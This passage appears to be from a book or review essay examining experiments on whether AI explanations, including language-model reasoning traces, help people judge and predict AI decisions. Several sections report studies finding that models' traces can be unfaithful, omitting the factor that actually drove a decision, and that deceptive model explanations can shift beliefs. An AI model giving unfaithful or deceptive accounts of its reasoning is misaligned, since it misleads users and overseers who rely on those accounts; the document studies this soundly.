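In the experiments on reviews, income and reoffending, a fixed procedure or a researcher produced the explanations, but a language model writes its own. Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model and asks why it refused the woman with the missed payment. The language model writes a clear paragraph saying that self-employed people have irregular earnings and that someone who has already missed one payment is likely to miss another. The bank could check SHAP values by recalculating them from the loan model's scores, but it can't check this paragraph that way. The language model produced it as it produces any other text, and could probably have written an equally clear paragraph in favour of lending.

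Even if irregular earnings played no part in the refusal, the paragraph's argument about them might still help the officer judge whether the woman will repay. An explanation can therefore inform him about the case without informing him about the model. It can also make him more willing to agree without informing him about either.

### What a reasoning trace reveals

According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of a model's reasoning trace rather than the trace itself. A language model can also write an explanation after giving its answer.

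Suppose the bank submits two applications that differ only in the applicant's nationality, and the model approves one and refuses the other. If both traces mention only income and missed payments, they are unfaithful because they leave out the factor that changed the decision. Palod and colleagues report that two groups, Chen and colleagues and Arcuschin and colleagues, found in 2025 that traces are not always faithful. Research from Kambhampati's own group found that the correctness of a trace correlates only loosely with the correctness of the answer that follows it, and that a trace can lead to correct answers without making sense to a reader.

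The model may still need the trace, since models perform better when they write one before answering. But a trace can contribute to an answer without describing how the model reached it. Evidence that explanations are not always faithful also doesn't show that they are usually unfaithful. In *A positive case for faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) defend models' explanations of themselves because the explanations help predict what the models do.

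An officer who sees only one trace would probably not notice if it was unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw each answer on its own found those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones.

### Visual puzzles in three stages

An explanation may help readers judge whether an answer is right even if they can't judge whether the explanation is faithful. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this by revealing an AI's answer and its explanation one after the other. Twenty-seven master's students solved up to 16 visual puzzles by picking the picture that completes a pattern. In one block, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answer and a few lines of reasoning. In the other, a neural network trained on such puzzles supplied the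 answer and a heatmap. The screen showed that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. At each stage, the students could change their answer and their confidence in it.

| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy on the puzzles by almost 13 percentage points, with little change in their confidence. The explanation made them more confident (p = 0.010) but about as accurate as before. It also didn't help them tell good advice from bad. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after they saw the explanation, and when it was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%.

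The rise in confidence is small, equivalent to one step up the scale on one puzzle in five, and the figure combines results for written explanations and heatmaps. Every student saw an explanation at the third stage, so some of the rise may come from considering the same puzzle again. The students had reconsidered it at the second stage without becoming more confident, but the AI had often just contradicted them.

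A little extra confidence could still matter if it makes people less likely to change their minds. When the AI's answer contradicted theirs, students who had been least sure of their first answer switched 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had been surest. The experiment doesn't show whether confidence that comes from an explanation has the same effect.

Cohen and colleagues then gave ten hard puzzles to each of 100 other students, in five groups of 20. People working alone got 24.6% right. The other four groups had an AI, which was right about six of the ten puzzles. These groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% right and did not differ significantly from one another, whether they saw only the AI's answer or something more.

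People who read Claude's explanations had an agreement rate of 84.2% but a recovery rate of only 16.2%. People who instead saw the neural network's estimated probability for each option had rates of 75.8% and 37.5%. This is weaker evidence against the explanations than it looks, because the differences in recovery across the four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), the groups had advice from different models, and the researchers selected the puzzles separately for each of them.

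People who saw the probabilities rated their understanding at 4.21 out of 5, about the same as the 4.10 from people who read an explanation, even though the probabilities gave no reason for any answer.

### Law school questions

Written explanations did much better in Cohen and colleagues' third study. Eighty students each answered ten questions from a law school admission test, with answers from GPT-5, a 2025 language model from OpenAI. The model was again right about six of the ten. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school questions.

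| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy | Rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% | – |
| Probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.26 |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.85 |
| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 |

With GPT-5's explanations, people accepted more of the AI's correct answers and recovered from more of its mistakes. Persuasion alone would have raised the agreement rate but lowered the recovery rate. This group was also the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Nobody in the study worked alone, though, so it's unclear how well the students would have done without help. Each group had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for accuracy and for recovery, so one of the two is presumably a copying error. But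 the group's 17-point lead over the next best is large and clearly significant.

Some of the gain probably came from how the researchers prompted GPT-5. They asked it for one or two sentences on each of the four options and showed participants the unedited text, so a reader could compare a weak case for the option the AI had picked with a stronger case for another. An expert's explanation gave a single rationale, which is less helpful to someone who suspects the answer is wrong.

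Cohen and colleagues suggest other reasons. Arguments in words suit a verbal task, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. GPT-5 is also more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had trouble counting the shapes in some of the puzzles, so the researchers had to give it the counts. The probabilities were of little use on the law school questions because GPT-5 often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. The task, the model and the kind of text all changed between the studies, so nobody can tell which of these caused the results to differ.

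GPT-5's explanations probably taught people about the questions. A good tutor's notes on the four options would have taught them the same things without explaining how GPT-5 works. The students may have been right to rate their understanding highly if they meant understanding the argument in the question, but the study doesn't show that they could have predicted GPT-5's next answer. Even this group left more than half of GPT-5's mistakes uncorrected.

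### Five ways to present an answer

Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of text on problems that readers could follow but mostly couldn't solve. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 language model whose reasoning trace is available, had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned $0.25 for every correct judgement.

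There were five groups of 25 people. The first group saw only the answer, the second also saw the trace, and the third saw a summary of the trace, as users of commercial chatbots usually do. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference, in percentage points |
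|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because these make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong. They add that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

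Their figures don't support this. If the trace had only persuaded people, it would have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. It raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People who saw the trace and people who saw arguments for and against the answer both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw no explanation. The argument for the answer comes closest to only persuading people, since it also raised acceptance of wrong answers, but by 3.8 points compared with 13.6 for right ones.

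The paper's main measure, "false trust", is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Without an explanation, it was 54.2 / (60.4 + 54.2) = 47.3%, the highest of the five groups. It was 43.9% with the argument for the answer, 41.9% with the trace and 40.9% with arguments for and against. So every kind of explanation helped somewhat on this measure too. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure without explanations to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but participants in the other groups also had limited knowledge.

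These results are uncertain because each percentage is based on about 100 judgements. That gives each percentage a standard error of roughly five points, and the difference between two groups a standard error of roughly seven. The trace's advantage on right answers is about twice that and may well be real, but the drop in accepted wrong answers from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be chance. The results section includes no significance tests, so firm conclusions about any of the five groups are premature.

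Which text is best also depends on how often the AI is right. When half its answers were wrong, people did equally well with the trace and with arguments for and against. If the AI were right 80% of the time and people judged its right and wrong answers as accurately as before, they would judge (0.8 × 0.75) + (0.2 × 0.46) = 69% of answers correctly with the trace and (0.8 × 0.677) + (0.2 × 0.531) = 65% with arguments for and against. They would be correct more often, 80% of the time, if they accepted every answer.

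Arguments against an answer can also be rather uninformative. In one example from Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 had solved a calculus problem correctly. The argument against its answer listed mistakes someone could make, such as getting a sign wrong or forgetting to halve the result, without showing that R1 had made any of them. A list like that could accompany almost any answer. It may help mainly by reminding readers that the AI makes mistakes, and if so, a short warning might work as well.

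### Texts that felt helpful

After each judgement, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the arguments in favour of the answer, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces.

People felt that they understood DeepSeek R1 best when they read the arguments, but a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them. V3 was given only the problem and R1's finished answer, so the arguments could not contain any information about how R1 had reached it. The trace may or may not have been faithful, but it at least came from R1.

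People were also much more likely to accept an answer when they said the trace had helped. They accepted 86.7% of those answers, compared with 35.6% when they said it had not. The other published figures make it possible to calculate how often the answers in each group were right. Out of 100 answers with a trace that people found helpful, they accepted about 87, of which 38 were wrong, and rejected about 13, of which seven were wrong. In total, 45 were wrong and 55 were right. The same calculation gives 44 right answers out of 100 when people did not find the trace helpful. Answers with a trace that people found helpful were only about 11 percentage points more likely to be right, but people were 51 points more likely to accept them.

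Some of this gap probably arose because people judged the answer before they rated the trace. Someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to call the reasoning behind it helpful. It would be better to ask for the rating first, or to have one group rate the traces and another judge the answers.

Participants had also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When they said they could not, they judged 46.7% of the answers correctly without an explanation, 51.2% with the argument for the answer, and between 56.7% and 58.9% with the other three texts, of which the trace did best. When they said they knew the answer at once, they judged 80.0% correctly without an explanation, but 63.6% with the trace and 61.5% with arguments for and against. If this drop is not due to chance in a small sample, reading a plausible text can lead people to reject things they already know.

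### When the model tries to persuade

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive an AI's explanations were. Half of their 320 participants predicted from census data whether somebody had a high income, and the other half predicted whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave a prediction for each case. Some participants saw only this prediction, while others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared one word at a time, as in a chatbot, partly so that people would not skip it.

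People with neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people without any (p = 0.03). The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately, but stronger language did not increase the effect, and accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.44). The effect seemed to taper off with the most persuasive explanations, perhaps because exaggerated and manipulative wording put people off. People also took longer to decide after reading these explanations.

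So GPT-4o's explanations could be persuasive without being intended to persuade. In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people with explanations followed both correct and wrong predictions more often, and that the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. This is the pattern we would expect if the explanations were "persuasive but not informative".

Some of the same researchers had worked on an earlier experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which explaining income predictions with rules did not make people follow the AI more. Prose may be more persuasive than rules, but the two experiments also used different AIs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

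The explanations of income and exam results could add little, because participants could already see the same facts about each person in a table. A trace for a calculus problem contains pages of working that a high school graduate could not have produced but can partly follow, and GPT-5's comments on the law school questions described features of the arguments that readers had missed. This may be why the traces and GPT-5's comments helped people spot wrong answers and GPT-4o's explanations did not. Confirming this would require an experiment that varied how much new information a text contains while keeping the task and the AI the same.

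Kim and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on general knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A source lets readers check the answer elsewhere, and an inconsistency, such as an explanation that contradicts itself, suggests an error. A company that polishes contradictions out of its model's explanations may therefore remove one of the few signs of error that ordinary readers can use.

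Two other experiments from 2025 also suggest that people believe language models' explanations too readily. Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence, and found that people overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the usual explanations. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did, which fits Nguyen's account of manipulators.

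### Predicting a model from its own explanation

None of these experiments tested whether people could predict the model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a counterfactual simulation test of this with yes/no questions. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted how GPT-4, a 2023 model, would answer a related question, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. Language models freely wrote three of the seven kinds of related question, and the other four followed fixed recipes, such as changing "all" to "some" or adding a relevant fact.

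With the explanations, people's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Hong and Roth nevertheless conclude that explanations help people predict the model, though their description of the gains as modest and uneven is better supported. Accuracy rose by up to six points on the questions that followed recipes and did not rise on the others. On hypothetical questions, which began by changing something the original question took for granted, people were right only 40% of the time even with an explanation, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

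The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Some had found a criterion in the explanation that applied to the new question. One read that a national programme provides free or cheap school lunches only to eligible pupils, and worked out what GPT-4 would say about whether American students are guaranteed lunch. Others relied on an irrelevant detail. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded from it that the model would judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as a case where an explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

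Much of the research replaces the volunteers with another language model, which is cheaper and gives more favourable results. In the same paper, explanations improved language models' predictions of the answers by between 15 and 31 percentage points on average. But when people and a language model made yes/no predictions about the same items, they agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A language model's ability to use an explanation is therefore poor evidence that a person can use it.

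The same researchers compared different kinds of text in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, with a language model as the predictor. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the predictor had to predict their exact answers to other questions about the same passages. Reasoning the models wrote before answering raised the predictor's success rate by 18 to 24 percentage points, while explanations they wrote afterwards raised it by less than five.

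Most of the gain had little to do with the particular model, so this result favours reasoning traces less than it seems to. Llama 3's reasoning raised the success rate by 24.0 points when the predictor was predicting Llama 3's answers, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting those of the other two models. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions that any competent reader could use. Some of this information nearly gave the answer away. In one case, the reasoning included a remark that the passage didn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the predictor had to predict the answer to a question about when that office was founded. The remaining quarter suggests that the reasoning also contained something specific to Llama 3.

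The predictor gained more from a clumsy, fixed template than from fluent prose. The template, which repeated in full the sentence that had most influenced a model's answer, raised the predictor's success rate by 10 to 17 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the same kind of evidence in its own words, the gain was about two points.

People may need fluent explanations more than language models do. Marusich and colleagues describe an experiment by Martens and colleagues, *Tell me a story!* (2025), in which language models turned SHAP values into short narratives. More than 90% of general users found the narratives more convincing than the SHAP values alone. The narratives also tended to greatly improve users' understanding of the model being explained, which the researchers tested objectively. The narratives had faithful information to convey because they were based on numbers calculated from that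 model, unlike an explanation that a language model makes up for its own answer.

### Wrong answers and high confidence

Language models can raise people's confidence even without an explanation designed to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model the researchers chose because it got almost all of these questions wrong.

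One of the experiments, with 812 people, also measured confidence. Half of the participants could win $0.10 for each right answer and lose $0.10 for each wrong one.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| **No money at stake** | | |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% |
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| **Money at stake** | | |
| Average confidence | 37.7 | 73.5 |
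| Correct answers | 33% | 17% |
| Declined to answer | 21% | 2% |

People who could ask the AI were right far less often than those who could not, and much more confident. When money was at stake, they asked it about an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 and gave more correct answers, but they remained almost as confident. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, answered most of the film questions correctly when the researchers checked, so people should rarely get this much bad advice in ordinary use. The experiment shows how people treat an answer they cannot check.

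Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had access to an AI with people who had none, so their study doesn't show what an explanation adds. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzles, the AI's answer alone did not raise students' confidence. But those students had just worked out their own answers, which the AI often contradicted. Most people have no opinion on a question like Marcoccia and colleagues' about the hairstyle of a minor character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. An AI's answer alone may be enough to make people confident when they have no answer of their own.

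In the last of the five experiments, the AI's answer appeared without participants asking for it, as it does above the results of many search engines. When no money was at stake, participants answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI, and 1% of the time when the AI's wrong answer was on the screen.

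## What helps people gain understanding rather than confidence?

The people who accepted an AI's wrong answers about films had no easy way to check them. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people check whether the AI's answer is correct.

### Answers that people can check

In one of their examples, an AI's answer is that a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, people can check this only by solving the maze themselves. If the AI marks the path, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know of many other problems whose solutions take a long time to find but little time to check.

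Even a poor AI can be useful if people can check its answers. Suppose an AI that sorts photos into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who gets 80% right alone can accept the AI's correct answers, classify the other photos herself, and get 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8) = 82% right. Someone who gets 50% right alone will reach 55%.

The same form of explanation can be enough to check one AI answer but not another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. Highlighted praise for a film's special effects isn't enough to confirm that a review is positive, so the reader still has to read the rest, where the reviewer may conclude that the film was terrible.

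Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results and judge that the explanations let people check the AI's answer in five of them. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when they saw just the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were known. They put the expert's arguments about law school questions among the explanations that people can't check, yet GPT-5's later comments on such questions helped students catch its mistakes. Fok and Weld accept that some explanations are easier to check than others and that this depends partly on the reader. This makes it hard to say in advance which explanations should work.

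They also conjecture that if the question is which of three exits is nearest, marking the shortest path to each would be enough. That seems too optimistic, because people could compare the three lines but would have to trust that the AI had found the shortest path to each exit.

A loan officer can't verify from any explanation that an applicant will default, because one person may repay while another with an identical record doesn't. He can only check facts that the score depends on, such as whether the applicant really missed a payment.

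### A correct answer and an understood decision

Fok and Weld argue that when an AI explains a single decision, helping people check the answer matters more than faithfully describing how the AI reached it. For example, an AI might guess that a maze has a solution and only then search for a path. The path wouldn't show how the AI reached its answer, but it would still prove the answer correct.

If an AI says that a maze can be solved and shows a path through it, a person who checks the path understands why the answer is right. She still doesn't know why the AI gave that answer, and she can't predict what it will say about the next maze. She understands the AI's decision too only if the path is faithful to how the AI reached its answer, for example because the AI answers "yes" only after finding a path.

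People often need only a correct answer. But the woman who was refused wants to know why the model gave her 0.8, and an officer can't tell her that just by confirming from her bank statements that she is a poor risk.

### When checking is worth the effort

People don't always check an AI's answer when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer.

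They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's path to that exit, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

In the largest mazes, people shown a marked path followed wrong advice less often than people shown only the suggested exit. In the small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that explanations help when a task is hard, but their estimate for the smallest mazes is so uncertain that the effect there could have been just as large. People also followed wrong advice much less often in small mazes than in medium ones, so there was less of it for the path to prevent.

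There is stronger evidence that the explanation must be easy to use. When the AI described its path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze, people followed wrong advice about as often as with no explanation, and more often than when the path was marked on the maze. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this followed wrong advice. But a program that can find the illegal step could also reject the path, so an ordinary AI is unlikely to offer such a clear warning.

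Larger bonuses also made people less likely to follow wrong advice, among another 114 participants who earned either $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze. If the AI is wrong one time in five and checking always leads to the right exit, checking adds an average of 0.2 cents per maze with the low bonus and 10 cents with the high one. Money was probably not the only motive, since a few participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

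In the last experiment, people could accept a smaller reward in exchange for an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a marked path than for written directions, so they preferred the explanation that helped them more. In several other experiments, however, the format people liked best was not the most useful.

The maze results show what can happen in very favourable conditions, where every mistake came with a visible sign. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that users can't necessarily tell from SHAP values whether a prediction is right. They also measured only which exits people chose, not what people knew about how the AI worked. The bank could still use the same principle by showing the original payment record next to "missed payment" on the officer's screen, so he could spot a clerical error in seconds.

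### Thinking before seeing the advice

A designer can also try to make people think even if they wouldn't choose to, an approach known as cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. People had to click to see the AI's advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first and then revise it if they wished.

The 199 participants looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. In a quarter of the cases, the list left out the main source of carbohydrates. Participants could have noticed this by comparing the list with the photo, but when the advice appeared straight away, most people followed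 it.

| First choice when the AI was wrong | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice delayed or on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

Forcing people to think recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice. It also didn't improve accuracy across all the meals, where people identified the right ingredient 56% of the time when they saw the advice at once and 57% of the time with forcing. These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right. So forcing probably made people rely less on the AI without making them much better at telling good advice from bad.

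Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy demanding mental work with people who don't. With forcing, the first group gave both the right ingredient and the best replacement in 11% of the cases where the AI was wrong, up from 2%. The second group's improvement, from 3% to about 6%, was not statistically significant. The researchers worry that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups. But finding a significant change in only one group doesn't show that the changes differ, and the gains in choosing the right ingredient were similar, at 21 and 17 percentage points.

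Forcing made the system seem more complex. In many cases, ratings of trust and of willingness to use the system fell significantly only among people who enjoy thinking. These people apparently disliked the method even though it helped them, so a company that chose its design by customer ratings might remove it.

A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. For each question, people answered alone, saw the AI's answer, and then received one of six kinds of support. Thinking first didn't protect them very well from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of the 203 right answers they had given on their own as soon as they saw the AI's. Two kinds of support were meant to make people reflect, one by asking questions about the AI's suggestion and the other by asking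 for their own input. Neither significantly improved accuracy, though with 18 people per group, the study could have missed a useful effect.

Neither experiment tested whether people could predict the AI. An officer who judges an application before he sees the model's score may make a better decision, but he learns something about the model only if he then works out why its score differs from his own judgment.

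### Knowledge to set against an explanation

People can dispute an explanation only if they have some idea of what the right answer should look like. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud while they used an AI (a random forest). Half used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography.

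All participants first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with the AI's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, LIME showed how much each feature or word had counted toward the AI's prediction. For the other eight, participants saw the two most similar cases from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
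| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| With feature attributions | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| With similar cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Some participants overrode the AI because they had a firm opinion about the answer. One, for example, knew that truck drivers can be well paid and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others disagreed with the weight the AI gave to a feature, or noticed that the AI seemed unreliable for that kind of case. People without a firm opinion tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong with the explanation. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less".

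According to the published counts, similar cases helped entirely by making people better at catching the AI's mistakes. People accepted 88% of its correct predictions with either kind of explanation, but they caught 21% of its mistakes with feature attributions and 44% with similar cases. Before seeing the AI's prediction, they had been right on 49% of the cases it got wrong, so even with similar cases they did slightly worse on these than they would have alone.

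| AI's predictions for the two similar cases | Mistakes that people corrected |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 |

People made most of their corrections when the AI had been wrong about both similar cases. In this experiment, that happened only when its prediction for the current case was also wrong, so people needed little knowledge of salaries or professions to spot the error. When the AI had been wrong about only one similar case, they had to decide which of the two was more like the current case, and they rarely corrected the AI.

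Chen and colleagues emphasise that similar cases disrupt people's own judgement less than lists of weights do, and can teach people about features they hadn't considered. Their transcripts show both effects. But the true answers included with the cases probably mattered more than the format, and lists of weights don't include them. Examples don't always help. In Casolin and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people who saw examples relied more on wrong advice.

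The participants were also unusual. Most were software engineers, researchers or data scientists, and 42% called themselves experts in machine learning. Thinking aloud probably also made them more attentive. They did learn from the similar cases that the model was unreliable for people like this one. That is useful to know, but it doesn't explain any of the model's predictions.

### Evidence instead of a recommendation

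In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI. The system may narrow the possibilities to a few, such as two likely diseases, and then offers evidence for and against whichever ones the doctor wants to examine. It doesn't recommend one, so she has to weigh the evidence herself rather than just accept an answer.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested part of this proposal with 375 people in Germany. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. The AI was a logistic regression, and its evidence was SHAP values, sorted into those for and against a high income and also described in words.

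Kornowicz measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth, so lower is better. If someone estimates an 80% chance that a person earns more than the median, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the person does and 0.64 if not. Always answering 50% gives 0.25.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
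| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request, as in Miller's proposal | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score were not significant, so evidence on request may not have been worse than the alternatives. But it didn't improve the estimates, and people took about ten seconds longer than without help. Only 63% of those who could request the evidence looked at both sides for all four people they judged, although a perfect performance would have earned them a £6 bonus. When they described how they decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about those people, compared with 3.1 for participants who worked alone. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking.

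This was a limited test of Miller's idea, which he intended for difficult decisions made by people with relevant expertise. The task had only two possible answers, so evidence for one was also evidence against the other. Anyone who compared the two sets of bars could guess the model's answer, which made the evidence close to a recommendation. SHAP values are also evidence about how the model calculates a score, which is less useful for judging what a person earns.

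Kornowicz also describes a more successful test by Le and colleagues in 2024. Participants classified house prices as low, medium or high from six features, and seeing evidence for each possibility improved their decisions without slowing them down. The evidence may have been easier to use because there were fewer features to consider and a third possible answer. But neither result shows that people understood the model better. Evaluative AI is designed to help people reach their own conclusion, so if it succeeds, the model may not make a decision for them to understand.

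### Practice and feedback

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' first meta-analysis. Only ten included a condition in which people learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback.

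As in the original meta-analysis, a positive *g* means that people with AI did better than either people or AI alone.

| Results with explanations | Number | *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is. For example, someone who sees one kind of explanation with several wrong answers can become suspicious when it appears again.

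The suggestion is plausible, but Berger and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs a direct test. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some people to get feedback and others to go without it. The 24 results with both feedback and explanations may come from tasks that suited people better in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked other characteristics of the studies one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, but several differences could together explain the effect. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every case, but people didn't do significantly better with explanations than with only the AI's answer and confidence.

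What people learn also depends on what the feedback is about. A loan officer who learns whether borrowers repaid can find out when to trust the model, but to learn how the model works, he needs to predict its score and then see the actual one. Baer and colleagues' participants practised this way, and some learned to predict the AI well, which checking individual answers would not have taught them.

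Explaining a decision in one's own words might also help. An officer who tries to write down how a bad item and self-employment combine will find out whether he can explain it. There is little evidence so far that this works for AI decisions. Chromik and colleagues asked all their participants to write an explanation, so their study can't show whether writing one helped. The closest encouraging result comes from Gajos and Mamykina (2022), who, according to Kornowicz, found that people made better decisions and learned more when they received an explanation without a recommendation. This may be because they had to draw the conclusion themselves.

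The bank could combine these methods cheaply. An officer would see an application, predict the score, write a sentence explaining his prediction, and then look at the model's score. He could then change one fact, such as employment, and predict again. He would soon be able to predict every score the loan model gives, but he would learn less about a real credit model, and the bank would have to test him on new applications to find out how much he had learned.

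Feedback about borrowers is much harder to get than feedback about the model. A loan may take years to go wrong, and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An officer could therefore learn a good deal in an afternoon about how the model scores applicants, but might need years to learn which scores are wrong.
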